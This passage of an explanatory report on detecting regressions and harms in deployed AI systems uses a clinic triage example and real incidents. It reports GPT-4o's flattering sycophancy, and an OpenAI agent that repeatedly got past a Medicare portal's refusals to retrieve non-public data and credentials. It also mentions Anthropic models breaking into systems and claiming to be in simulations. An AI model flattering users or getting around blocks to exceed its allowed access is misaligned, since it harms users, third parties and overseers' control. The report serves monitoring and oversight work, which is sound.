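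The final route in the log is a biased standard for judging a new version. Staff could correct the route, but they saw the old system's proposal and often accepted it. The receptionist accepted "routine" for the woman with pressure behind her breastbone, so a new version that chose "urgent clinician" would count as wrong. Later outcomes have a similar bias. A patient whom the old system sent to a clinician probably had an examination and may have a diagnosis, while a patient who got a routine reply may have neither. Banks have the same problem with loans, because they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Asking clinicians to judge the disagreements from the original messages avoids the first bias and reduces the second.

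### Shadow running and staged release

In shadow running, the new version receives live messages alongside the old one, and the clinic logs its decisions without acting on them. Both versions read the same medication lists at the same moment, so nobody has to reconstruct what the lists contained earlier. A day of shadow running would have revealed all 60 messages that version 14 misses, without misrouting anyone. The clinic has to pay for two runs of each message and must give the shadow version no permission to change anything. Patients and staff never see the shadow version's drafts, so the test can't show how they would react to them.

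A staged release can show those reactions. The clinic gives the new version to a small share of patients and increases the share if the results are good. It should assign patients rather than messages, so that nobody's conversation switches between versions. If 10% of patients had received version 14 for a week, the fault would have misrouted about 42 messages instead of 420. A smaller stage harms fewer people but provides less evidence. At 1%, the fault would affect an average of 0.6 messages a day, and none on more than half of days.

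A staged release can include an A/B test, in which similar groups use the old and new versions at the same time. Nubank first screens changes on simulated customers, then runs an A/B test on those that pass. Its staff used more than 16,000 simulated conversations to choose a replacement model. In the live test, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for human support rose by 8.82 percentage points, and customer satisfaction did not change significantly. Some of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the simulator, so an independent test would be valuable. The clinic would also need a different measure of success, because version 14 of C7 would do better on Nubank's measure by wrongly increasing the share of patients who never reach a clinician.

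### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A release can pass a live test and still be a mistake, as happened with an update that OpenAI withdrew from GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the updated model as "overly flattering or agreeable" and attributes this to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which OpenAI recognised as a possible danger to users' mental health.

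The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main signal that limited flattery. A replay should therefore test the whole release as users will receive it, even if each part has already passed.

Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but it had no release evaluation for it and hadn't asked the testers to look for it. It launched the model based on the positive results, despite the testers' impressions. The A/B test was a weak check because it partly measured users' immediate approval, which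 the new training signal also rewarded.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also said it would add sycophancy to its release evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish known limitations with its updates.

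### OpenAI's later use of replay

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a further step in the company's release practice, a large-scale replay of recent conversations. Staff remove the old model's last response from each conversation and have the candidate model write a new one. They search the new responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and count the familiar kinds to predict how often they will occur after release. They later repeat the count on live conversations to check the prediction. OpenAI says the results have already informed some deployment decisions.

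Williams and colleagues' paper covers about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI gives the median error as 1.5-fold, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated as 15 or about 7. When a rate changed by at least half between models, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its advantage was in the categories that changed most, which also matter most for a release decision. The researchers fixed these predictions before looking at the live results, although they used a version of the method they had updated after GPT-5.4's release.

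Replay also reduces the risk that a model behaves well because it detects a test. GPT-5.2 classified almost all traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

Whether this method would have stopped the GPT-4o update is less clear. Counting known faults would have missed the flattery unless someone had already defined it as a fault. The search for new faults might have found it, but the evidence that this search works comes from a single case. Williams and colleagues concluded in retrospect that the search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1.

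Even at this scale, OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The clinic's replay can miss errors that are much more common. If its clinicians checked all 5,000 replayed routes and found no errors of a particular kind, by the rule of three such errors could still affect up to 0.06% of patients, or six a day.

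## Detecting regressions in live operation

Replay would probably have kept version 14 of C7 out of service, but suppose the clinic skipped it and version 14 went live. The staff now have to notice a regression, meaning decisions worse than those of an earlier version or period. They can't chart the error rate, because nobody knows the right route for most messages on the day they arrive, so they have to rely on indirect signs. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that measuring a clinical model's performance after release requires true answers, which are often late, expensive or unavailable.

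### Signs that don't depend on the right answer

*Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends watching for drift in output rates and missing data. It lists excessive alerts, frequent overrides, problems in subgroups and changes in later outcomes as warning signs. The table applies similar indicators to the clinic.

| Indicator | Likely effect of the C7 fault | What it can miss |
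|---|---|---|
| Route shares | Urgent messages fall from 600 to 540 a day | Errors in opposite directions that cancel out |
| Constraint trigger rates | C7 falls from 200 to 140 a day | Dangerous messages that no version of the rule recognised |
| Overrides | A small rise, if staff notice the messages | Errors that staff accept |
| Complaints | A few, days later | Harm that patients don't recognise or report |
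| Fixed test messages | Some fail at the next test | Wordings not on the list, and servers the tests don't reach |
| Later outcomes | More hospital admissions after routine replies | Harm too rare to stand out |

Overrides are the hardest of these to interpret. On a normal day, staff move 10 messages from routine to urgent. If they catch one in ten of the urgent messages that version 14 misses, the number rises to 16, which is within ordinary variation. A fall in overrides could mean that the model has improved or that staff have stopped checking. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, tracks how often its clinicians leave a red warning from an AI assistant unresolved. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a high rate could mean that clinicians didn't see the warnings, didn't read them, or read them and chose not to act.

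If the clinic sent routine drafts without a person's approval, it would have no overrides to count. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses the same problem for software that reports normal scans without a radiologist. It suggests that radiologists read a random sample of those scans, because people report too few medical device incidents for incident reports alone to be enough.

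Fixed test messages would find the C7 fault fastest. Suppose clinicians write 25 messages about chest symptoms in words that patients use, and the clinic sends them through the live system every hour. Version 14 misses 30% of such messages, so if the clinicians' wordings are as varied as the patients', the chance that all 25 take the urgent route is 0.7²⁵, or about 1 in 7,500. The clinic's existing test would miss the fault because it relies on C7's own list.

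When the right answer isn't available for comparison, disagreement between models can also help detect errors. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes a monitor that uses an ensemble, a group of models working on the same case, to estimate how uncertain a prediction is from a radiology model that looks for bleeding in the brain. This method can miss errors because several models can share a blind spot and agree on a wrong answer.

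### Control charts

A control chart plots a count over time, with limits normally set three standard errors above and below its usual value. A count outside these limits raises an alarm. If messages arrive independently, the standard error of a daily count is about the square root of the count.

| Daily count | Usual value | Standard error | Lower limit | Under version 14 | Size of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
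| Urgent route | 600 | 24.5 | 527 | 540 | About 2.5 standard errors |
| C7 triggers | 200 | 14.1 | 158 | 140 | 4.2 standard errors |

The same 60 messages are missing from both counts, but the drop is easier to detect in the smaller count because it has less random variation. The chart of C7 triggers would raise an alarm at the end of the first day unless chance pushed the count back above 158, which has a probability of about 7%. The expected urgent count of 540 is inside its limits, so the urgent chart has only about a 28% chance of raising an alarm on any one day.

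This is the practical reason for logging every constraint that triggers. A clinic that logged only routes would have the weaker chart.

### Cumulative-sum charts

A control chart judges each day separately, so it ignores the fact that a count has been low all week. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the shortfalls. The statistician E. S. Page published the idea in 1954, and *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites recent research that applies it to medical AI. For detecting a fall, the running total on day *t* is

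*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* − *k* − *x*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the day's count, *μ* is the usual count and *k* is an allowance for small shortfalls the clinic wants to ignore. The total can't go below zero, so a run of busy days doesn't offset a later fall. The chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit *h*.

Suppose the clinic sets *k* to 12 messages, about half a standard error, and *h* to 150. Each day with fewer than 588 messages on the urgent route then adds to the total. In this invented six-day run, version 14 goes live on day 3.

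| Day | Urgent messages | 588 minus the count | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 581 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 607 | −19 | 0 |
| 3 | 551 | 37 | 37 |
| 4 | 534 | 54 | 91 |
| 5 | 547 | 41 | 132 |
| 6 | 528 | 60 | 192 |

The alarm comes on the fourth day of the fault, although every count was above the control chart's limit of 527. With these settings, a drop of 60 takes just under four days to detect on average, and random variation alone would cause a false alarm about once in seven years.

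For a drop this large, the CUSUM isn't much faster than the ordinary chart, which would take three or four days on average to detect it. The CUSUM is much faster for smaller faults. If version 14 had lost only 24 urgent messages a day, the ordinary chart would have taken about 50 days on average and the CUSUM about 13.

### Why real charts are less reliable

All of these figures assume that days differ only by chance. But patients may wait until Monday to send messages about problems that arise over the weekend. If 690 messages normally take the urgent route on a Monday, a fault that removes a tenth of them leaves 621, which is still above the daily average of 600, so the fault could be missed. The clinic should compare Mondays with other Mondays and treat public holidays separately.

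Counts also vary by more than their square root, because a heatwave or a news story about heart disease makes many patients write at once. If the urgent count in past logs typically varies by 40 from day to day instead of 24.5, a drop of 60 is only 1.5 standard errors. The clinic should therefore measure the variation in its own records and use it to set the limits.

The more charts the clinic watches, the more false alarms it gets. One chart with three-sigma limits (three standard errors on each side) gives a false alarm on about 0.27% of days, or roughly once a year. With 200 charts, one for every rule, route and age group, the clinic has a 42% chance of at least one false alarm each day, and staff would soon stop looking at the charts. Limits of four standard errors would cut this to about five false alarms a year across all 200 charts, and the expected count of C7 triggers under version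 14 would still be just outside those limits.

If a chart's baseline is the average of the last 30 days, 140 triggers will look normal a month after the fault began. The clinic should keep the old baseline until somebody has explained the change.

### A worse system or different patients

An alarm shows that a count has changed, but the cause may lie outside the system. For example, a hospital near the clinic might open a telephone line for chest pain, and 60 patients a day might start calling it instead of writing to the clinic. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* separates tests for a shift in the data from tests of the model's performance.

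| | Usual day | C7 fault | New telephone line |
|---|---|---|---|
| C7 triggers | 200 | 140 | 140 |
| Messages on the urgent route | 600 | 540 | 540 |
| Messages about chest symptoms, counted separately | 200 | 200 | 140 |
| Share of these on the urgent route | 100% | 70% | 100% |

Only the last two rows distinguish the fault from the telephone line. To fill them in, the clinic needs to count chest messages without using C7's current list, for example with a separate classifier or a frozen copy of an older list. Fixed test messages also help because their wording never changes, so a new result must come from the system.

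A changed mix of patients can also alter the error rate. Suppose the system misroutes 8% of messages from patients over 65 and 2% of the others. If a fifth of the messages come from the older group, the overall rate is 3.2%. If their share doubles to two-fifths, the overall rate rises to 4.4%, though the rate within each group is unchanged. A change in the mix can hide a regression too. If the error rate for older patients rises from 8% to 12% while their share of messages falls from a fifth to a tenth, the overall rate drops from 3.2% to 3.0%.

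To remove the effect of the mix, the clinic can weight each group's current error rate by its old share of messages. In the last example this gives 4.0%, which correctly shows that the system has become worse. A change in the mix may still need action, because when older patients start writing more often, the total number of their messages that are misrouted will rise even if the system hasn't changed.

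### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a regression that users noticed weeks before the company understood it. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's systems began misrouting some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that engineers had configured for an upcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load between servers caused more requests to be misrouted, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

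By then, deployments on 25 and 26 August had introduced two more bugs:

- A misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. An answer to an English question might contain a Thai word, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The bug affected three models until Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.
- A rewrite of the code that selects each token exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this fault, and the engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

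Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. It deployed a fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began, and the fix reached the last cloud platform two weeks later.

Before a release, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and deployed to a small group. These checks didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An evaluation that scores only the final answer would count a run in which Claude recovered from a mistake as a success. Anthropic also said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

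The pattern of complaints was also confusing because each bug had different symptoms on different platforms. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The compiler fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's load balancing change.

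Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits how and when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. The engineers therefore couldn't examine many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. Metadata can help, because engineers can compare complaint rates between groups of servers without reading any conversations.

Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that distinguish working systems from broken ones more reliably, and would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. It also promised better tools for investigating users' feedback without sacrificing privacy. It added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process and replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact but slightly less efficient calculation.

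### How a small segment hides a large fault

The routing error affected more users than the figure of 0.8% of requests suggests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. The service was therefore bad most of the time for some users, while others saw nothing wrong.

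An overall failure rate barely changes when a fault affects only a small share of traffic. Anthropic didn't publish failure rates, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose 5% of answers normally fail, and the rate rises to 50% on the wrong servers, which handle 0.8% of traffic. The overall rate rises by 0.36 percentage points (0.8% of 45), from 5.00% to 5.36%.

To compare two periods, reviewers rate a random sample of answers from each. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the failure rates before and after. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of answers they need from each period is about

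*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

With rates of 5.00% and 5.36%, *n* is about 59,000. Within the affected segment, where the rates are 5% and 50%, *n* is about 12. The formula is rough for such small samples, but the two values of *n* differ so much that this hardly matters.

Nobody knows in advance which segment to check, and checking many raises the chance of a false alarm. The extra work needed to correct for this is modest. If reviewers compare 100 segments and divide the 5% risk of a false alarm among them, they need about 28 answers per segment instead of 12. The total is 2,800 answers per period, less than a twentieth of 59,000.

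The search works only if the log records what distinguishes the segments. For Anthropic's routing error, this was the server. For the clinic, it could be the server, the version of each rule, the model's dated release, the patient's age group or the language of the message. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) proposes tracking overrides by type of case for a similar reason. In its lending example, evidence supports an AI's outputs well in ordinary income assessments but poorly for applicants who have been bankrupt, and a single average would combine the two.

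Dilution also weakens fixed tests. If each of the clinic's 25 test messages had a 0.8% chance of reaching a faulty server, there would be an 82% chance that none would. The clinic should send the test messages to every server instead of letting the load balancer choose.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem the following year. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the models. The models and the API were unaffected.

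| Change | Live from | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Faster answers that users found less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April | A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | Worse code |

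Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort as a deliberate trade-off. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much less delay, but the company misjudged which of these its users cared about, and no regression test could have measured users' preference.

The clearing bug was an ordinary defect, but it got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and few test sessions are idle that long. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, one of which suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug also stopped the software from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. Charting usage separately for sessions that had been idle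 and those that had not might therefore have pointed to the fault before any measure of quality did.

Anthropic tested a prompt instruction about length for several weeks and found no regression in the evaluations it had chosen. After complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but the reports were again hard to distinguish from normal variation, and neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first. Fortune (2026) reported that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions and that an executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering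 tasks". One user still found Claude Code barely usable after Anthropic had announced the fixes. It is impossible to tell from complaints alone whether they come from a remaining fault or from lost trust.

Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use exactly the version the public gets. It will run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and will gradually release any change that might reduce intelligence. The clinic's records already include settings and prompt versions, so its staff could compare decisions before and after such a change.

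### Monitoring in four health systems

Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, tested MedLog, a logging format they designed, on AI systems in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States. Their study is therefore not an independent assessment of the format, but it shows what can be learned about working systems from live records.

At Mount Sinai in New York, MedLog collected 2.9 million predictions over eight months from a model that predicted which patients would miss their appointments. For evening appointments, the model predicted a no-show rate of 31.7%, but the actual rate was 58.5%. This gap of 26.8 percentage points moved the overall average by only about 0.02 points, because evening appointments made up 0.07% of the records. The evening clinics offered a different mix of services, with 42.2% of appointments in women's health compared with 5.9% at other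 times.

The New York model also became less accurate during some kinds of severe weather. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who misses an appointment above a random patient who attends, was 0.646 overall (0.5 is guessing) but fell by as much as 0.084 in such weather. Patients behaved differently in storms and heatwaves while the model stayed the same, so restoring an earlier version would not have helped.

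In an intensive care unit in Bern, MedLog kept logs of a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. The logs revealed a fault that staff could not see at the bedside. Among patients who were within eight hours of circulatory failure, the model's average risk score fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since their last blood test grew from under two hours to over 22. The model apparently treated a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried. A doctor could easily have taken the falling score as a sign of improvement. Earlier offline tests had found only a minor effect, but they excluded the time points with missing measurements, where the problem was worst.

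The Bern team also used a CUSUM to monitor whether the model was less accurate for women than for men. The statistic reached 0.231, just above its warning limit of 0.225, and then fell back. Noori and colleagues think the spike probably came from the small number of patients in each 18-day period. With only 212 admissions in the whole pilot, a chart of accuracy by sex is bound to be unstable. A segment can therefore be too small to judge, as well as so large that dilution hides a regression.

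The paper also describes a case in which monitoring detected a real change that had little effect on risk scores. Clalit Health Services in Israel uses a model to predict which patients will need hospital care. In mid-2023, its monitoring detected a shift in the results of one blood test. Investigators traced it to a new testing kit that laboratories had started using in March. A simulation showed that after 18 months without a correction, about 1% of patients would have had a risk score wrong by more than one percentage point. The blood test carried little weight in the model, and the same shift in a more important measurement could have had a much larger effect.

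### When the supplier changes the model

The clinic doesn't control the language model it rents. Its records include the name of the dated release that answered, but a supplier can change the hardware, compress the model to save money or add hidden instructions without changing that name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) discusses suppliers that secretly replace the model the customer pays for with another. One tactic it analyses is to do this for only some answers, chosen at random, which would dilute the evidence as Anthropic's routing error did.

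A cheap way to check a model for changes is to send it the same tiny request repeatedly. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. Some suppliers also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages over two groups of responses. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, they shuffled the responses between the groups many times and counted how often the shuffled groups differed at least as much.

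In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single extra step of training. At the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two existing methods. Chauvin and colleagues then watched 189 services from 10 suppliers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They set the alarm threshold at 12 standard deviations or more above the running average because they had no way to confirm a change. Of the four suppliers they asked, two declined to give details and two didn't answer. The method needs log probabilities, but only 23% of the services they reached through a large gateway returned them.

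*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. The researchers look for short prompts to which a model, at temperature zero, sometimes gives one token and sometimes another because the two are almost exactly tied. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so that the model gives the same token every time. If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will still give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore use five prompts with three requests each, which makes the chance that all five ties look broken by accident (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000.

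A 23-day study of 53 services found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them: the supplier Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The other seven remain unconfirmed, although another entry in the same changelog may explain two of them.

*You've Changed* (2025) compares larger samples of generated text and can detect when a service that mixes answers from several models changes the proportions. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a service with an authentic copy of the model on the auditor's own machine. This works only for models that the auditor can obtain and run, but it can detect a substitution that was in place from the start, which a comparison with the service's earlier answers can't.

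None of these tests shows whether a changed model is worse for patients, so after an alarm the clinic should run the clinicians' full set of test messages through the model that day. An hourly request with the letter "x" would probably have missed Anthropic's routing error in August 2025, because it would usually have reached a healthy server.

### From an alarm to an action

An alarm is useful only if someone is responsible for responding to it. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan et al., 2025) describes a framework in use at Stanford Health Care that covers whether a system is running properly, is still accurate and still benefits patients and clinicians. A monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what they should do.

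| Indicator | Reviewed | Who acts | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' test messages, on every server | Hourly | Technician on call | Restore the last rules that passed |
| C7 triggers | Daily | Clinical lead | Search the day's routine messages for chest symptoms with an older list |
| Urgent route, by CUSUM | Daily | Clinical lead | Check whether the patients or the routing changed |
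| Ratings and overrides by segment | Weekly | Quality manager | Rate more messages from any unusual segment |
| Test for a changed model | Daily | Technician on call | Run the full set of test messages |

The technician can restore the old rules without knowing why the test failed. Anthropic's engineers took over a week to find the cause of the clearing bug, and a clinic that waited that long to restore the rules would misroute another 420 messages.

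## Why logs reveal harm without preventing it

Only some of the 420 messages that the clinic would misroute in such a week would injure a patient. The number of injuries depends on the number of faulty decisions a day (*n*), the chance that each one causes harm (*p*), the days until someone responsible knows of the fault (*D*) and the days it then takes to repair it (*R*).

expected harm = *n* × *p* × (*D* + *R*)

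Suppose 2% of the patients misrouted under version 14 of C7 suffer a serious delay in treatment, and a repair takes one day.

| The clinic detects the fault after | Messages misrouted | Patients harmed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day, as with the chart of C7 triggers | 120 | 2.4 |
| 4 days, as with the CUSUM | 300 | 6 |
| 30 days, as with a monthly review | 1,860 | 37 |

The 2% is invented, and a real clinic would struggle to measure the true figure. But the ratios between the rows are the same at any percentage, and more than 15 times as many patients are harmed when detection takes 30 days as when it takes one day.

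The clinic can use the formula to decide whether to speed up detection or repair. If it detects the fault after a day, cutting the repair time from a day to an hour almost halves the number of patients harmed, from 2.4 to 1.25. If detection takes 30 days, the same improvement only reduces the number from about 37 to 36.

Sometimes the clinic can still put a decision right after making it. Let *w* be the number of days during which this is possible. If the clinic contacts everyone affected when it repairs the rule, the formula becomes

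expected harm = *n* × *p* × max(0, *D* + *R* − *w*)

If a phone call within two days would save every patient from harm, the three results fall to 0, 3.6 and about 35. For a patient having a heart attack, *w* is close to zero, so faster detection protects only the patients who write after her. If an irreversible action happens only once, such as deleting a database, faster detection prevents no harm because there are no later cases.

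### Nobody reads the record

Anthropic's transcripts contained evidence of its models' break-ins for about three months before staff searched them. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told Bloomberg that Anthropic "found these hacks because they started looking for them". Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, called it negligent that Anthropic and OpenAI had not at first detected their own models' break-ins.

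OpenAI had a similar case in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent tried a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It got the portal's server to carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, and retrieved non-public data.

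| Date in 2026, Australian Eastern Standard Time | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am (18 June in UTC) | The agent gains access | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
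| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

The access took place early one morning, so even a review the next day would have come too late to prevent it. OpenAI didn't find the evidence until almost eight weeks later, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July prompted a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

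A program could have detected warning signs sooner. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese describes blocks that kept "telling the AI agent, 'no'" until the agent found a way around them. A monitor that paused a run after repeated refusals from an outside server might have stopped this run. It would also have paused many harmless runs, since websites routinely refuse automated requests.

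### The finding does not reach anyone who can act

The government did not learn of the flaw in its server until 29 days after OpenAI's security team had documented the incident. OpenAI could restrain its own models during that time, but only Services Australia could repair the portal, so anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

OpenAI then sent its warning to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, and began to validate it on Monday. The agency has a round-the-clock security centre, but the email didn't go there.

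No Australian law set a deadline for the warning. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Australia's parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying it is "better to inform, even with partial information".

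The damage appears to have been small. The portal held aggregate statistics, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". If medical records had leaked with the same delays, patients could have been exposed for three months before anyone told them.

A finding can also reach people with authority who decide not to use it. In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse-detection systems flagged a ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities". The company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, decided that the case did not meet its threshold, and banned the account, as The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* recounts. In February 2026 the account's 18-year-old owner became the suspect in the killing of eight people in Tumbler Ridge,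 British Columbia, most of them at a school. She also killed herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the story, said about a dozen employees had debated what to do. Some saw a sign of real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to warn the authorities, but the leaders declined (UNN, *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*, citing the BBC).

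Detection therefore worked months before the attack. The ban stopped misuse of the account but did not restrain its owner, and it ended OpenAI's record of what she was writing there.

OpenAI's threshold for a referral was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company told CityNews that it tries not to refer too many cases, because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns (*Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026). These concerns are legitimate. Suppose, for illustration, that one flagged account in 1,000 belongs to someone who will attack. Referring them all would send the police to 999 other people for each attacker.

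*OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province is suing OpenAI, alleging that it failed to notify the authorities. Nobody can know whether a warning would have prevented the shooting. The police had already dealt with the suspect over her mental health, so one more report might have changed little or might have led them to act.

### The event was never logged

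Reading the log more often doesn't help if the log doesn't record the harm. It then goes undetected until somebody outside complains, which may never happen.

A log usually records what a system did but not what happened to other people as a result. Anthropic's internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems, and Anthropic suggests that it would be hard to tell from the transcript alone that the model had caused any harm. The damage was on that company's computers, which the transcript did not cover.

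Services Australia also failed to notice the intrusion into its portal. Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The old portal may have kept no record of the commands it ran, which would require new logging, or it may have kept a log that nobody read, which would require someone to review it. An outsider couldn't tell which of these happened.

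A patient at the clinic with chest pain might receive a routine reply, tell nobody and die at home. The outcome field in her record would stay empty, as it would for a patient whose heartburn had passed. To find such cases, the clinic could ask nearby hospitals and the local registrar for lists of its patients who were admitted as emergencies or died, and compare these with the week's routine messages. It would need a legal basis for sharing the data, and the lists would arrive late. Without them, though, the clinic would have to rely on complaints, which the most seriously harmed patients are the least likely to make.

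### The record misleads

A reader who finds the right entry can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. On 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia by email that a review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys that give access to a system). But *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which OpenAI published 18 days later, included credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*. An agency that relied on the email would have had less reason to replace its passwords.

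A finding of "no evidence" is only as reliable as the search behind it. OpenAI should have told Services Australia which records it had examined and which it had not. This matters more if companies follow Kwon's advice to report early, because early reports will often be incomplete. Anthropic made a related mistake in July, when it took at face value its models' written statements that they were in a simulation.

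The clinic could also misread its log in a more ordinary way, by blaming only the receptionist who approved the reply to the woman with pressure behind her breastbone. Suppose it knows about the harm but retrains its receptionists instead of fixing the rule, then closes the case with version 14 still in service. If it takes another week to discover the mistake, the rule misroutes 420 more messages and, at 2%, harms about eight more patients.

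### Intervention and its limits

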